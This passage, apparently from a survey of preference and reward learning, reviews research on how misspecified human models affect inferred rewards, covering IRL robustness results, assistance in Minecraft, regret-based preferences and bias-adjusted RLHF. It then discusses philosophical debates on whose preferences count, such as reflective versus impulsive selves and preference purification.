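Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in three small grids, where the system inferred the reward at a goal. Some simulated people underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, and others were short-sighted. In both cases, small divergences went with small reward errors. The same was true in Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game from the study of false beliefs, when the simulated players misjudged the engines or were still learning.

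In a test with human data, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a single policy to imitate all of them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The system had to infer where the landing pad was. The researchers began with a near-optimal model of the player and gradually mixed in the imitation policy. As the model came closer to human play, the error in the inferred location fell, with no sign of a sudden failure.

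This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The system had to infer only one number, and the model improved by moving directly towards the right answer. Researchers who add a bias to a human model usually can't be sure they are moving it in the right direction. Combining ten people into one policy may also have hidden differences between them.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a stricter test. They assume unlimited data and ask when the inferred reward will have exactly the same best policies as the true one, and when it will rank all policies in the same order. The table shows which errors each standard human model tolerates.

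| Assumed model | Best policies still right | Full ranking still right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | No errors tolerated | No errors tolerated |
| Noisy rationality | Any errors, if the best action is still the most likely one in every situation | Only a wrong beta |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some errors, with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

The result for noisy rationality is quite reassuring, because the person's pattern of mistakes can be very different from the formula as long as they take every action sometimes and the best one most often. The raters who chose the short, better answer only 38% of the time fail this condition. Alice also fails it, because on each of the first eight days she was more likely to wait than to do the work.

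None of the three models is robust to a mistake about the person's discount factor or about the dynamics. This matters because engineers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to work out which one a person was using.

An invented example shows how a small mistake can cause trouble. Suppose one reward function gives 990 for entering a room and takes away 1,000 when the person leaves one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later loss is worth 990 on entry, so the visit is worth nothing. A system that assumes this factor can't distinguish this reward function from one in which the room is worthless, because both predict the same behaviour. But with a factor of 0.98, the visit is worth 990 − 980, or 10. If the room is actually worthless and the system has picked the first reward function, it will prefer this room to one worth 1 when it acts for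 someone whose factor is 0.98.

In 2023 Skalse and Abate expected an almost correct discount factor to lead to an almost correct reward, but left the question open. Their longer 2024 paper shows that this isn't guaranteed. They measure the distance between two reward functions from 0 to 1, based on how much a system could lose by optimising one instead of the other. They prove that the standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they describe as very large, however small the mistake about discounting or dynamics.

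### Why the two analyses reach different conclusions

Hong and colleagues also showed that for short-sighted people, the divergence is at most a constant times the error in the discount factor. This result and Skalse and Abate's can both be true, though they seem to contradict each other, because they make different assumptions and measure different things.

Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best. In their experiments, the unknown part of the reward was a single number, such as the value of a goal. That setup excludes a reward that gives points for entering a room and deducts more for leaving it. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, and their guarantee has to hold for the worst of them. They object that the data rarely determine a single reward in practice, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish when log-concavity should hold.

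The two measures of distance can also give opposite results. Suppose one person values tea 0.001 more than coffee, and another values coffee 0.001 more than tea. With a beta of 1, the first chooses tea 50.025% of the time and the second 49.975%. The two rewards are almost identical by Hong and colleagues' measure, but as far apart as possible by Skalse and Abate's, because a system that optimised one person's reward would always make the wrong choice for the other person.

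Skalse and Abate use near-zero rewards of this kind to prove that a tiny change in observed behaviour can lead to a large reward error. They concede that such rewards are unlikely in practice. Someone who barely prefers tea also loses little when they get coffee.

Hong and colleagues' limit can be too loose to help even when it applies. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the upper limit on the divergence is about 167, while the mistake about beta that doubled the inferred reward gap had a divergence of only 0.026.

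The more optimistic result therefore suits narrow tasks, where a designer can describe the reward with a few numbers. Skalse and Abate (2023) also note that restricting the possible rewards can remove the bad cases. For a general assistant, though, such a restriction is a strong assumption about what people could want, so the pessimistic result is safer to rely on.

### Declaring how far people fall short

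Some recent work tries to rely on less knowledge of the person. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) have the designer declare only how far each person might fall short of the best possible result, instead of assuming a formula for mistakes. The system then keeps every reward function under which nobody falls short by more than their limit, called the feasible reward set. If the limits are correct, the true reward is always in the set, and adding more people can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

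This works well for Alice. Suppose each day of delay loses her 0.01, and the designer declares that she falls short by at most 0.1. If $R$ is above 1, finishing on the last day loses her only 0.08, which is within that limit. If $R$ is below 1, she should not have done the work at all, and her shortfall is 1.08 minus $R$, which is within the limit only if $R$ is at least 0.98. The system can therefore infer, without a model of hyperbolic discounting, that she cares about the paper at least roughly enough to justify the effort.

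The raters with the length bias are a harder case. They chose the long answer 62% of the time although it was worth 1 less, so their average shortfall is 0.62. If the designer declares that figure, the feasible set includes the true reward, but it also includes rewards under which the long answer is up to 1.63 better. Declaring 0.3 instead would exclude the true reward.

Kim and colleagues then choose the reward in the set that most favours the observed behaviour over a poor baseline, such as random choice. These raters chose the long answer more often than a coin toss would, so the rule would pick the reward that favours that answer most strongly. The rule assumes that people do much better than the baseline, but these raters do worse than it.

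Kim and colleagues simulated a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. They measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short under the inferred reward. With their method, this error fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With a maximum-entropy method that pooled all the data, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

They also trained a small language model on arithmetic tasks using five simulated demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five tools. The learned scores ranked the correct answer above one with at most one error 70% of the time, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy method. So the approach can combine partial knowledge from several people if they have different gaps.

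The main difficulty is setting the limits. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the system's performance, but acknowledge the need for better methods. A limit is also an assumption about how wrong people are, though a much simpler one than a full account of their biases.

### Learning from several environments

A reward inferred in one environment may fail in another. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system that requests demonstrations under different dynamics. The system first tries each available environment in turn, then chooses the one where a demonstration should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

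A variation on the room example shows why this helps. Suppose the person gets the 990 for trying the door and loses the 1,000 only if they get in. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two cancel when the door always opens. If the door sticks half the time, the expected loss is halved to 495, so trying the door is worth 495. Someone with that reward would keep trying the door, while someone who thought the room worthless would not.

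The paper proves that doubling the number of rounds of demonstrations roughly halves the loss from using the inferred reward. In its experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally useful reward.

The main results assume that the demonstrator follows a noisy-rationality model with a known beta. For demonstrators who don't quite fit the model, Villin and colleagues report that the guarantees still hold, with an extra error proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour. The guarantees therefore weaken gradually, as Hong and colleagues hoped. But the system must know the dynamics of every environment, and the demonstrator must respond to them correctly, which a player who misjudges gravity would fail to do in every version of the game.

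### What to measure in real people

Researchers could work around the missing true reward by paying people, because they would then know most of what each person is trying to achieve. For example, they could offer people different sums to finish a dull task by a deadline, and have a system infer each person's sum from their daily choices. People also dislike dull work to different degrees, so the researchers would first have to find the smallest payment each person would accept for doing the task immediately.

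The system should then use what it has inferred to make decisions for the same people under new deadlines, delays and rules. The most useful measure would be how much less money each person gets than they would from a system that knew the true sum. Researchers could compare a system that assumes noisy rationality, one that models the relevant bias and one that makes no inference. They should fit the models to each person separately and plot the shortfall against how far each model diverges from that person's choices.

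If losses rose gradually with the divergence, even under the new rules, Hong and colleagues' optimism would be justified for tasks of this kind. If models that predicted the original choices almost perfectly caused large losses once the rules changed, Skalse and Abate's worst cases would be a practical problem. And if noisy rationality did worse than no inference for many people, developers would have good reason to stop using it as the default for such tasks.

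Payments can't determine what someone wants from a career or a friendship. In those cases, researchers would have to compare the inferred reward with people's later judgements of their choices, and those judgements can be mistaken too.

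## Do more realistic models of people produce better systems?

Researchers can't observe a real person's reward function, but they can still test models of human behavior. They can give people a goal and see which model best helps a system serve it, or add known mistakes to the training data and see which model handles them best. In tests so far, more realistic models have helped with some tasks and made little difference to others. Few of these tests tried the finished system with real people.

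### A partner for building houses

The broadest comparison comes from Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help a player build a house from a blueprint that only the player can see. The player and the assistant share a reward, gaining a point for each correct change to a block and losing a point for each wrong one. The assistant has to work out the plan from the player's actions, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses.

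The human model doesn't define the objective here, which is to finish the house. It stands in for the player during training, so it determines how the assistant learns to interpret a player's moves. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight human models:

- Two pursue the reward almost perfectly. One learned with PPO and a bonus for randomness, which approximates noisy rationality. The other uses AlphaZero, a planning method that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess.
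- Three imitate recordings of five people building houses.
- Three combine imitation with planning. They search for moves that earn reward, but favour moves that a person would be likely to make.

The table shows how well the models matched real players, using the imitation and combined models trained on all the recordings.

| Human model | Prediction error | House built after 5 minutes | House built after 20 minutes |
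|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy rationality (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The prediction error is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each real move. An error of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15%, and an error of 12.23 to about one in 200,000. Imitation predicted single moves best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. Adding planning made the predictions slightly worse but the pace much more realistic.

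Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each human model and tested it with the others. Assistants trained with human models that combined imitation and planning generally did best, and those trained with the two models of nearly rational players did worst. Another model predicted people's next move better than the most useful one, but the most useful one also assumed that people were trying to finish the house.

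This comparison took place entirely in simulation, and six of the eight simulated players were derived from the same recordings of five people. An assistant trained with one of those six was therefore tested mostly with players derived from the same recordings as its training partner. The nearly rational players also worked more than twice as fast as people in the first five minutes, and a slower, noisier version might have trained a better assistant.

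Sixteen people later played with the assistant trained on imitation and planning. They needed significantly fewer actions than when building alone, and rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The whole method therefore works with real people, but the study can't show how much the realistic human model contributed, because nobody played with an assistant trained on noisy rationality.

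### Judging the outcome or the decisions

A model of how people choose also needs an assumption about what they are comparing. The original video-clip method assumes they compare the total reward within each clip, called the partial return. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best ones available.

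In one example, a clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it hasn't yet hit, and another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The scrape is the only penalty in either clip, so a system that adds up the rewards in each clip would predict that people prefer the first car's driving.

When each action has a certain result, the regret of a clip is

$$V(\text{start}) - \big[\text{rewards in the clip} + V(\text{end})\big]$$

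where $V$ is the most reward anyone could still earn from that point. Suppose a robot loses 1 for every step it takes to reach a goal five steps away. One clip shows it moving two steps closer, and another shows it moving two steps further off. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard formula predicts that people will be evenly split. But the first has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3), or 0, while the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7), or 4. At a beta of 1, the regret model predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

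The standard formula can also miss a disastrous error in the reward. If the system learned that each step earns 1 instead of losing 1, the difference in total reward between two clips of equal length would stay the same, so comparing them couldn't reveal the mistake. The robot would then avoid the goal to keep walking. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of preferences based on regret always identifies a reward whose best policies are correct, while preferences based on total reward sometimes don't.

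To find out which model fits real people, the researchers taught participants a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 in the game, hitting a sheep lost $50, and most moves lost a dollar or two. Because the researchers had set these amounts, they could compare any learned reward with the true one. Across 1,812 preferences from 50 people, regret predicted choices better than total reward did, and the rewards learned using regret tended to produce better driving.

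That is good evidence for a more realistic model, since real people made the choices and the researchers measured how well the resulting policies performed. The researchers also made the best route hard to see from most squares, which should have put the regret model at a disadvantage. But they excluded people who did poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep. The remaining participants were probably better than average at recognising good decisions, an ability the regret model assumes people have.

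The advantage may not extend to ordinary chatbot training. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when a system treats preferences based on regret as if they came from total reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports that the earlier paper showed that the main method of fine-tuning language models follows from either assumption. Raters usually compare single answers, which the method treats as single steps, so the two assumptions differ little. They could differ more if raters judged an assistant's work over a long series of steps.

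### Training people to fit the formula

Designers can also reduce misspecification by keeping the formula and changing how people give feedback. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this in the same delivery game. They taught all participants the game's rewards, aiming to change how people expressed preferences but not what they were trying to achieve.

In the first experiment, some of the 124 participants saw each clip's total reward or its regret beside the clip. Their preferences fitted the corresponding formula better than those of people who saw neither number (p < 0.01). The rewards learned from their preferences also led to near-optimal behaviour more often at almost every dataset size. But a designer who could display these numbers would already know the reward, so this experiment shows only that people's feedback can shift.

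In a second, more practical experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught ten people to judge by total reward and ten to judge by regret, and compared them with ten who learned neither. Both kinds of training made people's preferences fit the intended formula better. Training in regret also improved the learned reward, but training in total reward led to comparatively poor results. Getting people to fit the model more closely therefore doesn't guarantee a better objective.

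In a follow-up experiment, newly assigned participants had the same training but then gave preferences about a different game, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth. Those trained in total reward still followed it, but the preferences of those trained in regret were no closer to the regret formula than untrained people's were. The researchers suspect fatigue, because regret is harder to calculate and the people who learned it reported more trouble concentrating. Rewording the question took much less effort, but its effects were significant only for some formulas in some settings.

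Training raters could be worthwhile for a company that employs the same people for months. It would be less useful for feedback from ordinary users, who haven't agreed to be trained. Because the researchers told participants what to want, the experiments can't show whether such training would also change people's own values.

### Lowering beta when a choice looks biased

Horter and colleagues tested whether giving each comparison its own beta could protect a language model from biased feedback. Another language model estimates the probability that bias influenced a choice, called the bias score. Beta falls from near 1 towards 0 as the bias score passes a threshold $\theta$, and $k$ controls how abruptly it falls. With $k$ at 10 and $\theta$ at 0.5, a bias score of 0.8 gives a beta of about 0.05, and a score of 0.2 gives about 0.95.

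Suppose three raters choose the biased answer, a fourth chooses the correct one, and the judge assigns those scores correctly. With beta at 1 for everyone, the best-fitting reward scores the biased answer 1.1 higher than the correct one. With the adjusted betas, it scores the correct answer about 2.6 higher, because each suspect choice starts with only a twentieth of the influence of the trusted one. If all four raters had chosen the biased answer, the reward would still favour it, because a low beta can't reverse a judgement.

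The experiments used much steeper settings. With $k$ at 30, as in the larger experiment, beta drops from 0.95 to 0.05 as the bias score rises from 0.1 below the threshold to 0.1 above it, so in practice the method works almost like a filter.

Horter and colleagues used two collections of questions designed to expose cognitive biases. BRU has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy. CogBias has about 29,000 usable cases covering 29 biases. The researchers reduced each question to a choice between a correct answer and one that a bias would favour. They then simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times as often as the correct one.

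The table shows how often a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters gave the correct answer on CogBias after training on different mixtures. Before this training, it was right 42.4% of the time.

| Biased labels per correct label | Beta fixed at 1 | Beta adjusted for bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

On BRU, with three biased labels for each correct one, the adjusted method scored 49.2%, while fixed betas gave scores of about 9% or 10%. But that test had only 21 questions, and the improvement over the untrained model was not significant. Training on CogBias did not significantly harm the model's performance on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

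The judge had to consider the rater's choice as well as the question. When beta depended only on whether the question seemed likely to cause bias, the BRU score fell to 9.4%, no better than with a fixed beta. This version discounted right answers along with wrong ones, even though a right answer is especially informative when the question fools most people.

These improvements are large but depend heavily on the judge. On CogBias, scores improved by over 80 points for biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for those it recognised less than 55% of the time. Each pair contained one correct and one biased answer, so identifying the biased answer also identified the correct one. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random betas, but not with discarding suspect choices or training directly on the judge's choices. Either of these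 simpler methods might work just as well.

Simulated raters also make the task simpler than it would be with people. A real rater may prefer a longer answer partly because of its length and partly because it contains something useful. The judge would have to decide how much of that preference to discount, with no known correct answer to check against.

### Learning the rules behind someone's choices

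A model of people can be worth having even if it predicts no better than a simpler one. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) wanted to learn the rules people follow when deciding which of two patients should receive a kidney. They used choices made by 15 people in one earlier study and 40 in another. The patients differed in features such as number of dependents and the years of life they would gain from the transplant.

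The model first converts each feature $i$ into points with a learned rule $h_i$, then compares the totals:

$$P(\text{choose patient 1}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i h_i(\text{patient 1}) - \sum_i h_i(\text{patient 2})\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This is still the Bradley–Terry formula with a beta of 1. The realism is in the rules, which can have thresholds or depend on another feature.

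For example, someone might give a patient one point for having any dependents, however many there are. If two patients are alike except that one has three dependents and the other has one, the model predicts that this person chooses each one half the time. A model that gave a point for each dependent would predict that this person chooses the patient with three dependents 88% of the time.

Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person and tested it on choices that weren't used to fit it. They also simulated five decision-makers who followed rules that people had described in interviews. The table gives the average accuracy.

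| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rules | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, ordinary logistic regression was at most one point behind the learned rules. The rules had a clearer advantage with simulated people, but Cousins and colleagues had programmed the simulations to use the kinds of rules the model was designed to learn.

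The richer model adds an account of how a person decides that someone can inspect. One participant seemed to care mainly about whether a patient had any dependents, and considered extra years of life only for patients who had none. Logistic regression was almost as accurate for this person (76% compared with 78%) but revealed neither rule. If the participant saw the rules written out, they might object that years of life should also matter for patients with dependents, and the designers could then change the system.

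The rules are still only a hypothesis about how the participant thinks, since a model can predict choices well without copying the reasoning behind them. The simulated people provide a check, because their real rules are known, and the model recovered thresholds that logistic regression smoothed over. But Cousins and colleagues haven't yet tested whether users understand or trust the learned rules. Their model also assumes that people choose more consistently than they sometimes do, so it may describe an idealised version of the person.

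### Language models that expect people to be rational

Instead of writing a formula, designers could ask a language model what a person would do. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, tested this on 9,831 choices between gambles, each answered by at least 15 people. A typical choice might be between a sure $5 and a 50% chance of $10.

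When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4o usually predicted that people would take the gamble with the higher average payoff. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that rule, compared with 0.48 for people's real choices. The correlation between its predictions and people's choices was 0.61. When it was asked to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers came closer to what people do.

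Liu and colleagues also asked the models to infer preferences from choices. The models ranked 47 decisions about sweets by how strongly each suggested that someone liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97. Earlier psychological research found that people also assume others choose rationally, even though they often don't themselves, which explains how GPT-4o could do so well here and so much worse on the gambles.

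The studies by Evans and colleagues and by Alanqary and colleagues scored models of people by their agreement with onlookers, which is a reason for caution about both studies. Onlookers can overestimate how rational someone is, and a model that agrees with them will make the same mistake. It may seem very human to its evaluators and still misjudge the person it is supposed to help.

The models in these tests date from 2024. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced language models give more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, and often give rational answers in tasks about beliefs. But they studied the models' own answers, and a model that chooses as people do won't necessarily predict people well. Training on human choices seems a more direct remedy. Liu and colleagues note that Binz and Schulz fine-tuned a language model on the same collection of gambles and matched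 the performance of earlier models built for that data. But good predictions about gambles might not carry over to career choices.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending their method to chatbots by having a language model play the user, possibly after fine-tuning it on real conversations. The fine-tuning may be essential, because without it the simulated user could be too rational, as were the two human models that produced the worst Minecraft assistants. An assistant trained with a user who always explains the problem clearly might be badly prepared for one who leaves out the most important detail.

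### When realism has paid

More realistic models of people have helped most when a system had to interpret a series of actions, as in Minecraft and the delivery game. A single choice between two options provides less information for a detailed model to use, and logistic regression did nearly as well on the kidney decisions. In simulations of small environments, the right model of a bias can also help a great deal. The results for KTO and Humanline don't show that copying human perception made them work.

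Bias-dependent beta helped enormously when most of the labels were wrong and the judge could identify the wrong ones. The benefit could be much smaller on real preference data, which may contain fewer and subtler biased labels. It could also disappear if the judge shares the raters' bias, such as a preference for long answers.

No study here trained several systems that differed only in their human model and then had real people use each one. Laidlaw and colleagues came closest, because they had already trained the assistants needed for such a test. They could ask new players to build houses with assistants trained using the noisy-rationality, imitation, and imitation-with-planning models, without telling them which was which. If players finished just as quickly with the noisy-rationality assistant, the advantage of the more realistic models would hold only with simulated partners.

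For language models, researchers could collect real raters' judgements on questions with known answers, including some questions designed to provoke a bias. They could then train three models on these judgements, one with a fixed beta, one with an adjusted beta and one with the suspect choices removed, and a fourth on the judge's choices alone. If removing the suspect choices worked as well as adjusting beta, a simple filter would be enough. If the judge's choices alone worked as well, the human judgements would have added nothing, and the system's objective would have come from the judge.

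## Who decides what counts as a mistake?

To correct someone's choices, a system needs a standard for which ones were wrong, and behaviour alone can't provide it. Suppose someone decides at 8 p.m. to be asleep by 11 but is still watching videos at 1 a.m. A system could help them stick to the plan or keep watching. Designers who call the late viewing a mistake have sided with the plan, and they need a reason to do so.

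### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model the user of an online platform as two decision-makers. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen, and if the item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one. If not, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the platform, knowing that the impulsive self may keep the user there too long.

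Four quantities determine how a visit goes:

- $v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- $W$ is the value of what the user could otherwise do in that time.
- $q$ is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- $p$ is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which the paper calls moreishness.

While the reflective self is interested, each item brings a net benefit of $v - W$. This lasts for $1/(1-q)$ items on average. The user then wants to leave, but stays as long as each new item appeals to the impulsive self. That adds $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each of them wastes $W$. In total,

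$$\text{benefit} = \frac{v - W}{1 - q} - \frac{pW}{1 - p}, \qquad \text{length of visit} = \frac{1}{1 - q} + \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away altogether. The table gives an example with $W$ at 1 and $v$ at 2.

| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items per visit | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
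| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| Much more moreish | 0.9 | 10/11 | 20 | 0 |

Two of these changes double the length of a visit, but one also doubles the benefit while the other eliminates it. A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell them apart. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to help its users, so greed doesn't explain the harm. A well-meaning outsider who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank the content would have the same difficulty. This is the same inversion problem as in the smart pantry example, but here there is a formula for the harm.

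They also prove that if the platform can change only the moreishness, visits are always longest when the user's benefit is zero. Beyond that point the user quits, so the platform would see engagement climb steadily and then suddenly drop to zero.

Moreish content isn't always bad, since it may also be more worthwhile. Suppose an item's value is $2 + 0.4p$ instead of 2. The benefit is then highest, at 11, when $p$ is 0.5, and falls to zero when $p$ is about 0.93, which is again where visits are longest.

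In all these results, Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective self's benefit and leave out what the impulsive self gets from each item. They acknowledge that one could describe the person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, and say that they treat the reflective self's as the "actual" ones. If the impulsive self's enjoyment of each unwanted item counted for 1, it would cancel the wasted time, and the extra viewing would do no harm.

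Siding with the reflective self seems right for a viewer who has to get up at six, but less obviously right for someone who plans only duties and has fun only by breaking those plans.

### Feeds built from what people say they want

There is good evidence that people's plans differ from their behaviour. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues describe how Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films but stream lowbrow ones. They also cite an experiment in which researchers paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. Afterwards the participants used it 22% less and reported greater well-being, which suggests that some of their earlier use was habit.

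Recent studies have compared feeds ranked for engagement with feeds ranked by what users say they want. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults said they preferred high-quality news sources, but their engagement showed no such preference. The feeds they curated for themselves had less in common with an engagement-maximising feed than randomly ordered feeds did, so ranking for engagement gave these people less of what they asked for than random ordering would have.

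*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found a milder mismatch. When users chose which values their feed should express, the resulting order was uncorrelated with the order in their existing engagement-based feed. The engagement-based feeds expressed personal values more strongly than social ones, with average scores of 4.14 and 1.55.

These studies show that the two kinds of ranking differ, but not which one is better for people. Someone who asks for serious news may be describing the reader they would like to be. The Facebook experiment comes closer to measuring benefit because it recorded how people felt, but it compared using the site with not using it, rather than one ranking with another. A direct test would assign people to one ranking or the other for several months and track their sleep, mood and knowledge of the news. Even then, someone would have to decide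 how much each outcome matters.

### Is there a consistent person underneath?

Economists who want to correct for mistakes often try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen without them, an approach known as preference purification. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that this approach implausibly assumes that each of us has a perfectly consistent agent inside, trapped in a shell of faulty psychology, and that removing the faults would reveal what this agent wants.

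In one experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who already had the mug, and could sell it, valued it at $7.12. The difference seems irrational, since both groups could go home with either a mug or money. But the difference doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, and there may be no correct value.

Infante and colleagues doubt that the inner agent is the slow, reflective part of the mind, as a defender might suggest. They argue that this part evolved later than the fast, automatic part and seems mainly to help when the automatic part runs into difficulty, so psychology gives no reason to expect that it could produce a complete and consistent set of preferences by itself. This is a problem for the two-selves model, in which the reflective self can work out whether a visit will be worthwhile on average.

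They also imagine Joe, who visits a cafeteria and takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is like Joe but has unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control, and knows every published fact about food. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and how much healthier the fruit would be, but no known rule of reasoning determines how much pleasure is worth how much health. If reasoning doesn't settle the choice, SuperReasoner can take whatever is at the front without making an error. Purifying Joe's preferences would then not reveal whether Joe really wants the cake.

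This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone has a full set of hidden, consistent preferences. It is much weaker against particular corrections, some of which Infante and colleagues accept. If two energy companies sell the same product, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff because the prices are confusing has presumably made a mistake. Infante and colleagues also allow that a two-self model may be reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. The case for correction is therefore stronger for a smoker on a fifth attempt to quit than for someone who occasionally stays up late.

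The philosopher Daniel Hausman disputes Infante and colleagues' criticism of his defence of purification. In *On the Econ within* (2016), he questions whether purified preferences lack a psychological basis and whether there is so little evidence for claims about them. Infante and colleagues reply in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that his defence still depends on an inner rational agent.

A defender could rely on ordinary facts about the person instead of assuming an inner agent. The viewer set an alarm, complained about being tired and regretted the last three late nights, which is enough to conclude that they would rather have gone to bed. But this works only when the facts agree. If the viewer also regrets going to bed early one night and missing the end of a series, someone still has to decide which regret counts.

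Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest use of the same mathematics, called regularisation. An economist whose model allows each worker only one home has to choose one address for people who have two, and can do so without claiming to have discovered where they really live. Engineers could likewise fit a consistent reward function to inconsistent choices because their software requires one. This is sensible, but the engineers could then no longer justify overruling a choice by saying that the reward function shows what the person truly wants.

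### Counting only unambiguous choices

Some economists have tried to do without hidden preferences. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose that one option is better for a person than a second only if the person never chooses the second when both are available. They prove that this standard never ranks options in a circle, and that no other standard that always respects people's choices can rank more options.

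The late-night viewer shows how cautious this standard is. At eight o'clock they choose sleep over a third hour of videos, and at eleven they choose the videos. Neither option is unambiguously chosen over the other, so the standard doesn't rank them. But if the viewer picks a drama over celebrity clips at both times, then by this standard the drama is better for them. A system that followed it could improve what the viewer watches, but would have no basis for deciding when they should stop.

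Bernheim and Rangel explain why the viewer can't settle the conflict by choosing which of the two choices should count. The viewer would have to make this new choice beforehand, at a distance from the temptation. Some people think that distance improves judgement, while others think we appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of us. The viewer would need yet another choice to give this one special authority, and so on without end.

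Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to set aside choices that people make while misperceiving their options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look left for traffic that comes from the right. They don't want to be hit, so stepping out is a poor guide to what is good for them. On this account, a choice is a mistake if the person makes it under such a misperception and it conflicts with what they choose in better conditions.

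They apply the same idea to addiction. Citing evidence from neuroscience, they argue that repeated drug use damages the brain's ability to predict rewards when something associated with the drug is present. On that view, a smoker's decision to light up after smelling smoke in a bar shouldn't count, but a decision made at home to avoid the bar should. If the smoker always chooses to quit when no such cue is present, quitting is unambiguously better for them.

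This is a better reason to overrule a choice than disapproval of smoking, because it depends on evidence about how the choice came about. It also doesn't justify overruling a smoker who calmly buys a carton, knows the risks and has no wish to stop. To apply it to the late-night viewer, a designer would need evidence that autoplay makes people misjudge what another hour of videos will be like, not just evidence that they keep watching.

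### What a better-informed person would choose

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the "nudge", use a more demanding standard. As Infante and colleagues explain, Thaler and Sunstein judge people's decisions against the ones those people would have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

Attention and information are the easiest of these to defend. A smoker who underestimates the risk of lung cancer would probably want to know the true figure, and a viewer who has lost track of time would want to see a clock. If either then acts differently, the system has helped without deciding what they should care about.

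Self-control is harder to defend as part of a neutral standard. For the viewer, complete self-control means sticking to the eight o'clock plan, so this condition assumes what the standard was supposed to establish, that the plan was right and the later urge wrong. Unlimited cognitive abilities are an odd condition too. A viewer who had them might find the videos dull, but that is no reason to take the videos away from the actual viewer.

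### Values that may not be comparable

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty, which would remain even if a person were well informed and faced no temptations. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these values sometimes have no common scale. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor consider the two equally good.

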